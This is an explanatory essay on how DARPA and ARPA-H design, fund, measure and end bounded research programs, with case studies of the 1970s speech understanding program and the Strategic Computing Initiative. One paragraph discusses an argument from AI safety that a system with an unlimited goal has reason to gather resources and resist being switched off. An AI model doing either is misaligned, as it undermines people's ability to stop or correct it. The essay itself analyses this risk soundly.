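# DARPA and ARPA-H programs: ambitious research run as bounded projects, and whether AI research agents could work the same way

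## How a DARPA or ARPA-H program is set up and run

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funds research too risky, or too far from use, for the military services to fund themselves. It has no laboratories. Its officials design programs lasting a few years and pay companies, universities and outside laboratories, known as performers, to do the work. The Eisenhower administration created the agency as ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, and kept it separate from the services, whose rivalry some people blamed for the Soviet head start. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) traces that history, including the addition of "Defense" to the name in 1972. DARPA now has six technical offices and a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has asked Congress for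 $5.039 billion for 2027. DARPA's *Our Research* gives an older count of about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs at any one time.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is a much younger attempt to do the same for medicine. The Biden White House's *ARPA-H Concept Paper* (2021) took DARPA as the model, and ARPA-H (2024) dates its establishment to March 2022. Congress gave it a permanent legal basis that December, in a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The agency is formally part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, but its director reports to the health secretary and the law bars it from having offices on the existing NIH campuses. ARPA-H's budget request, *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), lists 132 staff and more than two dozen programs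 launched. The agency had 27 program managers in fiscal 2025, against a goal of 50. The request for 2027 is $945 million, the same amount the president sought for 2026, when Congress appropriated $1.5 billion.

An ARPA agency keeps control of research after funding it, whereas most public funders choose among proposals and then leave the researchers to do the work. Azoulay and colleagues, who had all worked on a National Academies review of ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version, treat this continuing control as one of four features that define the model. The others are freedom from ordinary administrative rules, programs that managers design themselves, and managers' discretion over whom to fund. They suspect that the features work better together than when an agency adopts only some of them, but note that nobody has yet studied this for research programs.

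### The manager and the pitch

A program begins as one person's proposal. ARPA-H expects candidates for program manager to bring one. They start with a single page, and ARPA-H's guide *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (August 2026) explains how to fill it in. ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application* describes the later steps. A technical lead on the staff helps the candidate refine the concept over a couple of rounds, and the candidate then gives a "job talk" to the staff and meets the leadership. Once hired, the manager goes over the idea again with academics, companies and other parts of government before asking the director's office to approve it.

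DARPA also hires people for their ideas, but hiring someone does not mean approving their program. Jinendra Ranka, who managed DARPA programs from 2008 to 2013, writes in his essay *DARPA* that approval can take anywhere from a few weeks to a few years. In the meantime, a manager can pay for "seedlings", small, quick studies that provide enough evidence to move an idea, in his words, "from disbelief to doubt". The manager should also have worked out at least one technical approach that might succeed, because they can't estimate cost or schedule without one. But Ranka warns against building the program around that approach alone, because a program needs several competing approaches.

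Program managers at both agencies serve short terms. The U.S. Code sets an ARPA-H program manager's term at three years, which the director may renew once for another three. The director's term is four years, renewable once for another four. DARPA's terms are less fixed. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers typically serve less than five years, and Ranka describes a first contract of two years and a usual stay of three to five. Both agencies say that short terms create urgency and bring in new ideas.

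Designing a program uses up much of a manager's limited term. At ARPA-E, the design stage can take 18 months of a 36-month term, so each manager usually creates only one program, according to Azoulay and colleagues. ARPA-H hopes each manager will create a new program every 12 to 18 months. An ARPA-H program runs for three to five years, so it will often outlast its creator's time at the agency. ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?* treats the handover to a successor as normal. The official who judges the final results may therefore not be the one who promised them. That may be a good thing, since ARPA-H itself warns applicants that it is easy to turn into a salesperson for one's own ideas.

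### The eight questions

Both agencies evaluate every proposed program using a set of questions written by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. The left column below paraphrases the questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The right column gives the main things ARPA-H asks for under each heading in its 2026 guide, which lists time before cost.

| Heilmeier's question | What ARPA-H asks for |
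|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | The health problem in one sentence, and the thing the program will deliver in another |
| How do people do it today, and where does that fall short? | Figures for the shortfall, which can later serve as targets |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | Why it was impossible five years ago, and why nobody would have done it five years from now without ARPA-H |
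| Who cares, and what would success change? | Who would adopt the result, and whether the gain is 2 percent or tenfold |
| What are the risks? | The likeliest and gravest reasons for failure, which the milestones should then address |
| How much will it cost? | Usually $50 million to $150 million, by phase and by task |
| How long will it take? | Usually three to five years, in two or three phases |
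| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Results that an independent party can mark as achieved or not |

The answer to the last question sets most of a program's limits. ARPA-H distinguishes three ways of stating a result. A qualitative target is to help a lot of people, a quantifiable one adds a commitment to calculate how many, and a quantitative one gives the number, such as 70 percent of the population. The agency wants the number whenever possible, and its examples include a fourfold drop in recovery time and a hundredfold drop in cost. ARPA-E set a target of this kind in its 2010 storage program, GRIDS, which was open to any new idea for storing electricity on the grid, provided that the applicant could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Applicants were free to choose the chemistry or machinery, and Azoulay and colleagues report that the industry later adopted the figure as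 its own benchmark.

ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023) included two further questions. The ninth was about fair access to the result, and the tenth was about how people might misperceive or misuse the program and how the manager would prevent it. The 2023 guide also listed, under risks, the danger that a technology with both peaceful and hostile uses might do great harm. The August 2026 guide omits all of this, although the agency's application page still lists ten questions. The risks left in the newer guide are to the program itself: that the science will not work, that the teams will not cooperate, or that doctors or insurers will not take up the result. A manager can therefore answer all eight questions well without considering how someone might misuse the result if the program succeeds.

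### From approval to contract

The director decides whether the program goes ahead. At ARPA-H, a Science and Technology Board also approves it, and the agency then notifies Congress of the launch. That step took 39 days in fiscal 2025, and the goal for the following year was 30. The agency next publishes a solicitation, a public call for proposals that states the goals and technical requirements but leaves the method to the applicants. ARPA-H deliberately keeps the application window short. Most of its programs also hold a day when potential applicants hear from staff, and DARPA managers often run a similar workshop where applicants can find partners.

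Ranka gives timings for DARPA, which usually solicits proposals through a Broad Agency Announcement. Writing and clearing the announcement takes about a month. Proposals are due 45 to 60 days later, and a good one takes several people a month to write. The manager and a team of government experts then spend two months choosing among the proposals, and contracting takes another three months. Ranka estimates that it takes about six months to get from approval to the start of work, though his steps add up to closer to eight. Either figure is quick for a multimillion-dollar government contract. ARPA-H says it usually selects its performers less than a year after announcing a program.

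ARPA-H aims to commit 60 percent of each year's appropriation within the first year, but it reported committing only 6.9 percent in fiscal 2025. It can commit the rest later, so the money was not necessarily wasted, though the slow pace is at odds with the agency's description of itself as a "time machine for health".

Program managers have unusual freedom in choosing performers. A conventional funder asks outside experts to score proposals and funds those with the highest average scores, which tends to put new ideas at a disadvantage because reviewers disagree about them. DARPA managers can choose without any outside review. ARPA-E managers collect reviews but treat them as advice, and about half of the projects they funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected on average scores alone, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Managers also use this freedom to fund competing approaches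 to the same problem. ARPA-H suggests dividing a program into technical areas, and one sign of a good area is that a manager can imagine two to four approaches to it without knowing which will work best. Managers can even assemble the teams. Robert Taylor, who ran DARPA's early computer network, the ARPANET, passed over the defense contractor Raytheon in favor of a group that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman because he thought the group was a better cultural fit.

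Both agencies can use Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary government contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The two sides can therefore negotiate their own terms on matters such as intellectual property, and companies that avoid government work may accept such terms. For each Other Transaction at ARPA-H, the U.S. Code requires the manager to explain to the director why the project needs one, get the director's approval, and report on the work every year. The agency must also hold a competition wherever practicable.

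### Milestones, payment and gates

A milestone is a stated result due by a stated date. Under its agreements, ARPA-H pays performers only as they reach their milestones, so a team that misses one can run short of funds before anyone has decided to cancel its project.

Phases are separated by go/no-go gates, where funding continues only if the performer has met set criteria or the agency decides to continue anyway. DARPA has relied on these gates more under some directors than others, but it has required performers to report progress every quarter throughout. ARPA-H's statute requires the manager to review each project within 18 months of the award and before paying out further funds.

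The U.S. Code gives the ARPA-H director the power to "restructure, expand, or terminate any project or program" that is not achieving its goals. Under the same section, a program manager only recommends termination. ARPA-H's own descriptions give managers a larger role. According to one of its pages, they may "re-scope, extend, or cancel projects", and a recruitment notice lists "terminating what isn't working" among their duties. In practice, managers probably make the judgment, directors hold the legal authority, and specialist agreement officers negotiate the terms. Ranka compares DARPA's director and the head of the technical office to a board of directors overseeing a manager who is effectively the program's chief executive. Most of these leaders have managed programs themselves, and he says they do not hesitate to end one that misses its measures. Alicia Jackson, ARPA-H's director,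 likewise told Congress in a 2026 letter that her agency ends failing projects quickly, but she did not say how many it had ended.

Milestones can change during a program. Ranka expects measures to change as a manager learns more about the problem, and ARPA-E managers often revise a project's milestones, budget and schedule while it is running. They increase budgets more often than they cut them. Azoulay and colleagues note that missing a major milestone makes termination far more likely but does not trigger it automatically.

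There is some evidence against managing research this closely. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, backs individual scientists and lets them change direction. An earlier study by Azoulay and others found that its scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants tied them to aims fixed in advance. That comparison covers only academic biomedicine and counts papers, which ARPA agencies are not trying to produce, but it does suggest that the limits reduce exploration. Azoulay and colleagues reply that exploration still happens under the ARPA model, but at the level of the manager, who searches for the problem, picks a mixed set of attempts at it and drops the poor ones. If that is right, a program's success depends heavily on how good its manager is.

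### Close-out and transition

Funding ends with the period of performance, or earlier. ARPA-H considers a performer ready to leave once it has shown that the idea works. The agency then hopes for a transition, in which someone else takes the result further, perhaps through a clinical trial, an application for regulatory approval or private investment. ARPA-H asks managers to name likely partners while they are still designing the program, and to say what might keep those partners away. DARPA aims for a prototype, on the theory that people find a working machine more persuasive than a paper.

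Ranka estimates that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and pass their results to users. This is a former manager's estimate with no records behind it, and it excludes programs that hit every technical target but produced something nobody wanted. He does not regard the rest as failures. He says DARPA calls a program a failure if the manager misunderstood the problem, set poor measures or overlooked a risk, but not if the problem proved too hard to solve at present. This definition encourages people to try difficult things, but it also makes the agency's performance hard to judge from outside, because almost any disappointing result can be presented as a lesson.

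When a program closes, the manager and support team usually leave for other jobs, and DARPA moves the resources to other priorities.

### What is bounded, and what is not

Azoulay and colleagues, with ARPA-E in mind, give the example of a $30 million program that pays ten teams $3 million each. Suppose the manager splits each award into $1 million for a first phase and $2 million for a second (a split invented here for illustration), and four teams miss their targets at the end of the first phase. If she drops them, $8 million of second-phase money becomes available. She can divide it among the six remaining teams, about $1.3 million extra for each, or use it to bring in a new team with a different method. Or she can conclude that the targets were badly chosen, revise them and keep all ten teams.

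The program manager cannot recover the money already spent on the first phase, which may be as much as $10 million. To raise the program's $30 million ceiling or change its subject, for example from batteries to solar panels, she needs approval from the director who approved the program. She also cannot extend her own term beyond the agency's limit. The teams have even less authority. They can ask for more time or an easier target, but they cannot grant themselves either.

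Work of this kind is bounded, meaning that its goal, time, money and permitted actions are limited in advance. Heilmeier's eight questions cover the first three. The answers to the opening question and the question about exams set the goal, and the answers on cost and duration set the money and the time. None of the questions covers what a performer must not do. The agreement between agency and performer sets that limit, along with ordinary law, such as the rules on testing new drugs in people. This limit is easy to overlook because it is mostly in place already when the performers are human.

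Projects and programs at DARPA and ARPA-H have end points, but the agencies' missions do not. A performer's project ends when its money runs out, when it delivers or when the agency cancels it. The program, which may contain ten such projects, ends after its last phase, however the projects turned out. DARPA exists to develop breakthrough technologies for national security, and ARPA-H exists "to accelerate better health outcomes for all Americans", and no result could show that either mission was complete. The agencies divide these missions into pieces, each small enough for a final test of whether it succeeded. Some aims are hard to divide this way. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, whose goal is to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand.

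This arrangement interests people concerned with AI safety because of an argument about goals. A system with an unlimited goal has a standing reason to gather money, computing power and influence, since more of each would nearly always help, and to resist being switched off, since it could then achieve nothing further. A system with a limited task may have less reason to do either, because extra resources are of little use beyond the task and it loses nothing by being stopped afterwards. Even a small task, however, gives it some reason to avoid interruption until the task is done. Human performers are an imperfect guide here, because the companies and universities that work for DARPA outlive their projects and would like another contract. A project's limits do not remove these wider ambitions, but they do mean that someone else decides whether the work continues.

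## The speech understanding program of 1971 to 1976: a target met and a program ended

In 1971 DARPA, then called ARPA, began a five-year, $15 million program to build computers that could understand speech. The agency had a written target before the work began, and one of its teams reported meeting it on time. DARPA did not fund a successor, and government funding for speech recognition largely stopped until the mid-1980s.

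Some experts had thought the field a waste of money from the start. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories compared its appeal to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea", according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history that quotes the original documents at length. *Spoken Language Communication with Machines* (Pieraccini and Lubensky, 2005) reports that Bell Labs then gave up speech recognition research for almost a decade. To fund the field after that, ARPA needed a goal that outsiders could check. Its computing office asked a study group led by Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, what a speech system could realistically do and by when.

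### The specification

The group first considered a system that would handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. Its report of May 1971 concluded that three years was "not enough time" for this and proposed an easier system with a five-year deadline. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the final terms, which come to this:

- The system would accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of General American English.
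- They would use a good microphone in a quiet room, and the designers could tune the system slightly to each speaker.
- The vocabulary would be 1,000 words, "slightly selected" by the designers.
- The grammar could be "highly artificial" and the task "highly constrained".
- The system would misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences.
- It would take at most a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second.
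- It would be ready to demonstrate in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* converts the speed limit into about 300 million instructions per second of speech. The error limit applied to meaning, so a system could miss a word and still pass if it worked out what the speaker wanted. Hearsay-II, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of its test sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9 percent.

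The specification set numerical targets for vocabulary size, error rate, speed and completion date, but not for the grammar, so each team could decide how many different sentences its system had to distinguish.

### Four systems, three different tests

ARPA's computing office held the contracts, so it could decide whether the work continued. Four systems reached the final evaluation in September 1976. Carnegie Mellon built two of them, Harpy and Hearsay-II. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth. The Stanford Research Institute also worked on a system but ran it only with a simulated word recognizer, so it has no comparable score. Dennis Klatt, a member of Newell's group, reviewed the program in 1977, and his review became the standard account. The figures below come from a 1979 survey, as reproduced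 by Erman and colleagues.

| System | Task | Test | Average number of permitted next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Constrained | Many speakers | Not set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 or 46, with two grammars | 9% or 26% | 85 |
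| HWIM | Travel planning | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were tested on the same task with the same data. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point, so its 56 percent error rate does not show that BBN's methods were ten times worse than Harpy's.

The small size of the tests is another reason for caution. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error was two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. Reddy reports a 16 percent error for Hearsay-II on the easier grammar, from a different set of about 100 sentences. Harpy's 5 percent was about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, which is harder to attribute to luck.

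Hearsay-II and Harpy came from the same university but worked very differently. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases, which posted their guesses to a shared database called a blackboard. A scheduler decided which guess to pursue next. Erman and colleagues think Harpy did better mainly because it could examine more possibilities, it had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, and its builders had tuned it more thoroughly. Hearsay-II's final set of programs dated only from August 1976, a month before the evaluation. Yet researchers soon adapted the blackboard design to other problems, including image understanding and protein crystallography, a benefit that the program's target did not measure.

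### How Harpy found a sentence

Carnegie Mellon developed Harpy by first building systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, was fast but inaccurate. Dragon, which James Baker completed in 1974, stored all permitted sentences as one network and searched every path through it. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), compared the design choices behind the two systems, and Harpy combined the ones that worked.

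Erman and colleagues explain Harpy with a toy grammar of seven words that allows six sentences. A speaker can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something".

Before anyone spoke, a program turned the grammar into a network in which "please" led to "help" and "show", and each of those led to "me" and "us". It then replaced every word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it and adjusted the sounds where words met. Each path from start to end was one pronunciation of a permitted sentence. For the real task, with 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to prepare.

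When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and worked through them in order. It compared the first segment with the nodes that could begin a sentence and scored each node on how well it matched. It then compared the second segment with the nodes that could come next and added the new scores to the old. When two routes led to the same node, Harpy kept the one with the better score.

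After each segment, Harpy also dropped every route whose total had fallen too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. It slowed down when several routes had similar scores, because it kept them all, and sped up when one was well ahead. It usually checked only about 3 percent of the network. A badly pronounced sound early in the sentence did not necessarily eliminate the correct route, because later sounds could make up the difference. Harpy's answer was the complete route with the best score at the end.

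Harpy could only produce sentences that its grammar permitted. If a speaker said something outside the grammar, Harpy could at best return the permitted sentence that sounded closest.

### Why the grammar made the task easier

Seven words can form 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 four-word strings, but the toy grammar permits only four of them. It also allows at most two words at any point, so a recognizer must tell "help" from "show" but never "help" from "us".

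The same effect is much larger with a real vocabulary. Suppose that a recognizer comparing the right word with a wrong one makes a mistake once in 1,000 comparisons. The sentences in Hearsay-II's tests averaged seven words. With 33 permitted words at each point, the recognizer has to reject 32 wrong words seven times over. That takes 224 comparisons, and it gets about 80 percent of sentences right (0.999 to the power of 224). With 196 permitted words it needs 1,365 comparisons and gets about 26 percent of sentences right, although it is just as accurate in each comparison. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of one another, which real ones aren't, but it shows why HWIM had the harder job.

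When Hearsay-II's designers loosened its grammar, raising the average number of permitted next words from 33 to 46, its error rate rose from 9 to 26 percent. In another experiment, with 34 sentences, it misunderstood four with a 1,011-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, and seven with a 250-word vocabulary and a looser grammar. The samples are tiny, but in the second experiment the smaller vocabulary did not make up for the looser grammar.

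Even the average can be misleading. The looser grammar in that experiment permitted fewer words on average, 27 against 36, because the tighter grammar concentrated its choices at a few points in the sentence and left the rest easy.

IBM researchers, who worked on speech without ARPA money, wrote in 1983 that vocabulary size by itself was "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty. They proposed perplexity, an estimate of how many words are plausible at each step of recognition. The 1971 specification set no limit on that number.

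### Whether Harpy met the target

Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, says Harpy met the original goals and exceeded some of them. He calls the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Erman and colleagues also say Harpy was the only system that clearly met the specification, but Reddy co-wrote their paper.

Pieraccini and Lubensky, writing from IBM almost thirty years later, say that none of the four systems met the target. They accept that Harpy understood 95 percent of its test sentences, but object that it took 80 times as long as the speech, or four minutes for a three-second sentence.

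Their objection does not account for the computer named in the specification. Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech on a machine that executed about 0.35 million instructions per second, which comes to 28 million instructions. The machine that Newell's group had assumed would execute 100 million instructions per second and could have done the same work in about 0.28 seconds, while the target allowed a few seconds. Harpy therefore met the speed requirement as written by a wide margin, although it was slow to use on the machine it ran on in 1976.

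It is less clear whether Harpy met the requirements on speakers, because Newell's group had asked for "many" speakers and "slight" tuning. Harpy's test used three men and two women, each of whom first recorded 20 to 30 training sentences, and later accounts disagree about whether that was slight. Reddy's results for a much simpler task, recognizing spoken digits, show how much these conditions helped. Harpy got 2 percent of digits wrong after tuning to the speaker, 7 percent without tuning across 20 speakers, and up to 11 percent over the telephone. Telephone use was part of the system that the group had set aside in 1971 as too hard to build in three years.

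On balance, Harpy met the specification, with the terms about speakers read generously.

### Why DARPA stopped

The program ended on schedule after five years, so DARPA did not have to cancel it. Starting another program required a new decision, and the agency did not make one. KubeDojo finds no memo or other single explanation for this in the public accounts.

The results suggest some likely reasons why the funding stopped, though they don't prove them. Carnegie Mellon estimated that processing cost about five dollars a sentence. Harpy understood only the sentences its designers had provided for, and its network and the time needed to prepare it would have grown quickly with a richer language. Finding a military user for such a system would have been difficult. Heilmeier, by then DARPA's director, was also pressing computing researchers for practical results.

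### Specification gaming or a fair success

There is some force to the accusation that Harpy's success was specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a target in a way that misses its purpose. The purpose was a machine that understood speech, but Harpy succeeded by matching sounds against a list of sentences prepared in advance and stored compactly as a network. A team could lower its error rate without penalty by making its grammar more restrictive. BBN chose a looser grammar and scored far worse. Newell and Reddy, who helped write the target as members of the study group, also had an interest in it because they worked at Carnegie Mellon.

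But William Woods of BBN also served on the group, and his team could have chosen an easier grammar. The published specification expressly allowed an artificial grammar, so Carnegie Mellon was not exploiting a loophole that ARPA had overlooked. Harpy also beat Hearsay-II, which used the same grammar, because Harpy's search was better. In the 1980s Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system combined Harpy's way of searching a network with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of speech whose values a computer estimates from recordings. Baker's Dragon had already used a related approach during the ARPA program. Baker later co-founded a company, also called Dragon, which began selling a dictation program for personal computers in 1990.

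So this is at most a mild case of specification gaming. Harpy's builders met the specification. Most of the gap between their system and a machine that understands speech was already in the target, which the study group wrote in 1971 to be achievable in five years. The lack of a limit on grammar widened that gap and let teams report results that looked comparable but weren't.

### The return to speech, with shared tests

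The report by Newell's group had called for public data because, without it, nobody could understand what different teams were claiming. In the 1976 evaluation, however, the teams used different tasks, speakers and recording conditions, and Erman and colleagues found it "extremely difficult" to compare their results. KubeDojo is therefore too generous in crediting the evaluation with showing that public data could work.

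DARPA came closer to the group's proposal when it returned to speech in the 1980s. Charles Wayne, a program manager, organized the work around common tasks and an independent examiner, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the Resource Management program, every team trained its system on the same recordings and took the same test each year. The task was hardly more ambitious than Harpy's, since people read out sentences from a fixed grammar with a 1,000-word vocabulary. But DARPA and the teams could now see which methods worked better, and within a few years the teams had cut the share of words they got wrong from 10 percent to a few percent, according to Pieraccini and Lubensky.

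In the early 1990s, DARPA made the task harder with its Air Travel Information Systems program, which used spontaneous questions with false starts, repetitions and corrections. Conventional grammars failed on this material, and statistical methods did better. Later programs moved on to telephone conversations and broadcast news. An ordinary phone can now transcribe strangers talking freely, which is well beyond even the 10,000-word telephone system that Newell's group had put aside.

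## The Strategic Computing Initiative: machine intelligence on a schedule

The Strategic Computing Initiative was DARPA's attempt to produce machine intelligence within ten years by advancing chips, computers and AI software together. While the speech program had pursued one ability for five years, the new initiative was to produce vision, speech, language and reasoning, all running on computers that nobody had yet built, along with three military systems that would use them. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research between 1983 and 1993 and got better computers, but not machine intelligence.

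The fullest account of the initiative is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned. The agency argued with the historians over control of their findings and withdrew its funding before they finished. One DARPA official reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. The historians never got all the files they had been promised, and they found many of their best documents in the attics and garages of former employees. Most of the veterans they interviewed thought the program had been historic, which makes the book's less favorable verdict more credible.

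### Two ideas of what the money was for

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's protocols, proposed the program in September 1982. He asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years for microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, and justified the sum by pointing to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had similar aims. Kahn was sure that well-funded researchers would produce useful things, but he would not say which things or when. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, because the explorers could not have known in advance what they would find.

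Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the idea but did not think Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted military applications, dates and measures of progress. In his second draft, in May 1983, Kahn tried to satisfy him with two diagrams: a pyramid in which advances rose from chips through computers and AI software to military uses, and a time line leading to demonstrations. Roland and Shiman think the two were incompatible. A manager following the pyramid would fund research broadly and see what it made possible, while one following the time line would fund whatever the next demonstration needed.

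Cooper settled the matter while Kahn was in the hospital that September. He asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist he had recently hired, to rewrite the plan. Her version put the military applications first and used them to determine what the researchers had to deliver. Kahn agreed to supply the dates if the document named no author. He got them by asking experts, mostly from laboratories that DARPA already funded, where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. As with the speech target of 1971, many of the people making the forecasts stood to receive the contracts.

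### The plan of October 1983

The result, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), set out a program in five layers, from the bottom up:

- Shared infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service for making experimental chips.
- Microelectronics, in silicon and in gallium arsenide, a material that withstands radiation better.
- New computers, most of them parallel machines, which divide a problem among many processors working at once.
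- AI software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. An expert system applies a large set of if-then rules taken from human specialists.
- Three applications: a vehicle that would drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

The vehicle was meant for the Army, the assistant for the Air Force and the battle system for the Navy. DARPA wanted all three services involved, partly so they would adopt the results. Clinton Kelly, a DARPA official who helped outline the applications, chose ones that looked feasible and would intrigue the services, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

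DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over the first five years. The amounts for 1987 and 1988 would depend on progress. The applications were supposed to drive the research, but only $48 million, or 16 percent, of the $295 million for the first three years was for them. Most of the money, $159 million, was for chips, computers and AI software, as Kahn had wanted.

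### Breakthroughs on a timetable

Each layer depended on the one beneath it. The vehicle, for example, was to cross as much as 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers per hour, find its way by landmarks, examine a target and report back, so it needed software that could recognize obstacles and landmarks while it was moving. DARPA described an experimental indoor robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved. A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers per hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculation would have to run 15,000 times faster. Open country is also harder to interpret than a corridor.

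DARPA estimated that the vision software would eventually need a trillion operations per second, at a time when affordable computers performed fewer than 100 million. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase, and DARPA wrote of a million-fold one in its plan. Elsewhere in the plan, it put the vehicle's vision needs at 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second. The trillion figure was for long-range goals, which may explain some of the difference, but estimates this far apart were a poor basis for setting dates.

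The increase was to come from parallel computers running parallel vision programs, neither of which existed yet. The computers also had to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. According to the plan, manufacturers would therefore have to make devices a tenth the size of those in existing chips, and some of the techniques they might use were still in basic research.

An earlier draft of the plan had said that success depended on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman object that nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and that the plan left the application teams with a bad choice. The teams could design a vehicle around components that might never arrive, or use components already on the market, which would be ordinary engineering and would not advance the research.

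The risk grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that the chips, computers, parallel programs, vision software and vehicle each have an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, and that their delays are unrelated. The chance that all five are on time is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, and it is generous for a step that needs a breakthrough.

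### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA set the vehicle's vision software a harder kind of terrain every two years.

| Fiscal year | What the vision software was to do |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Model simple terrain and recognize crudely described objects, on smooth ground with few obstacles |
| 1988 | Recognize landmarks in simple terrain and match them to a map |
| 1990 | Recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, on rough ground with many obstacles |
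| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance while the surroundings change |

Route planning was a separate job for an expert system. DARPA expected the system to need about 6,500 rules and to perform 7,000 rule applications per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and performed 50 to 100 applications per second.

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle near Denver. In its first public test, in May 1985, it followed about a kilometer of paved road at roughly 3 kilometers per hour, slower than a person walks. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the system used in that test and the longer-range design the team was working toward. By 1987 the vehicle averaged about 14 kilometers per hour on a 4.5-kilometer road while avoiding obstacles, and it had made a first short trip across open ground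 at about 3 kilometers per hour.

The vehicle had made real progress and now drove at about four meters per second on the road. But most of the improvement in speed came on roads, which are easier to handle than open fields. A program that follows a road mainly has to find its edges, while one that crosses a field has to decide whether a dark patch is a shadow, a bush or a ditch.

The demonstrations, which Roland and Shiman discuss under the heading "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", probably encouraged this. A team with a deadline has good reason to choose a method that will work on a particular stretch of road by then, even if it would be useless anywhere else. It also can't wait for a computer that another team is still designing. One great advantage of the demonstrations was that the vehicle had to work outdoors, where people could see it fail, whereas a paper about a vision program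 can leave out difficult conditions such as shadows.

DARPA ended the project before the decade was over, when the vehicle was still far from capable of cross-country reconnaissance. Carnegie Mellon continued the research with a converted van called Navlab, and a small neural network later learned to steer it by imitating a human driver. The 1983 plan had relied instead on rules and explicit models of terrain.

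### The pilot's assistant and the battle system

The Pilot's Associate was to take over routine tasks in a fighter cockpit and warn the pilot of trouble, such as a part about to fail. Each pilot would train his own, which might adjust the controls to his preferred sensitivity after wing damage. DARPA thought that monitoring the aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, applied perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. Speech recognition would have to work in noise of up to 115 decibels, with the pilot wearing a mask and under stress.

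DARPA planned a good test of the assistant. Pilots would first use it in simulators, and DARPA would eventually compare their performance in mock combat with and without it. This would have measured whether the assistant was useful, whereas the vehicle's demonstrations measured whether the vehicle could complete a course. But DARPA could run the comparison only after all the parts worked together, so it couldn't help DARPA decide early on whether to continue.

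The naval system would show the commander of an aircraft carrier group where friendly and enemy forces were, suggest what the enemy intended, propose responses and simulate the outcome of each. Once the commander had chosen a response, it would write the orders and track how they were carried out. DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second. Understanding written English would take another billion instructions per second, and understanding spoken English with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take about 20 billion more.

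For the battle system, DARPA could build on an expert system it was already working on with the Navy aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. A battle system could also be useful even if only part of it worked. A commander could use a program that checked the readiness of ships even if it could not guess what the enemy intended, but a vehicle that could detect the road and not a ditch would crash.

### Why the reviews did not correct the plan

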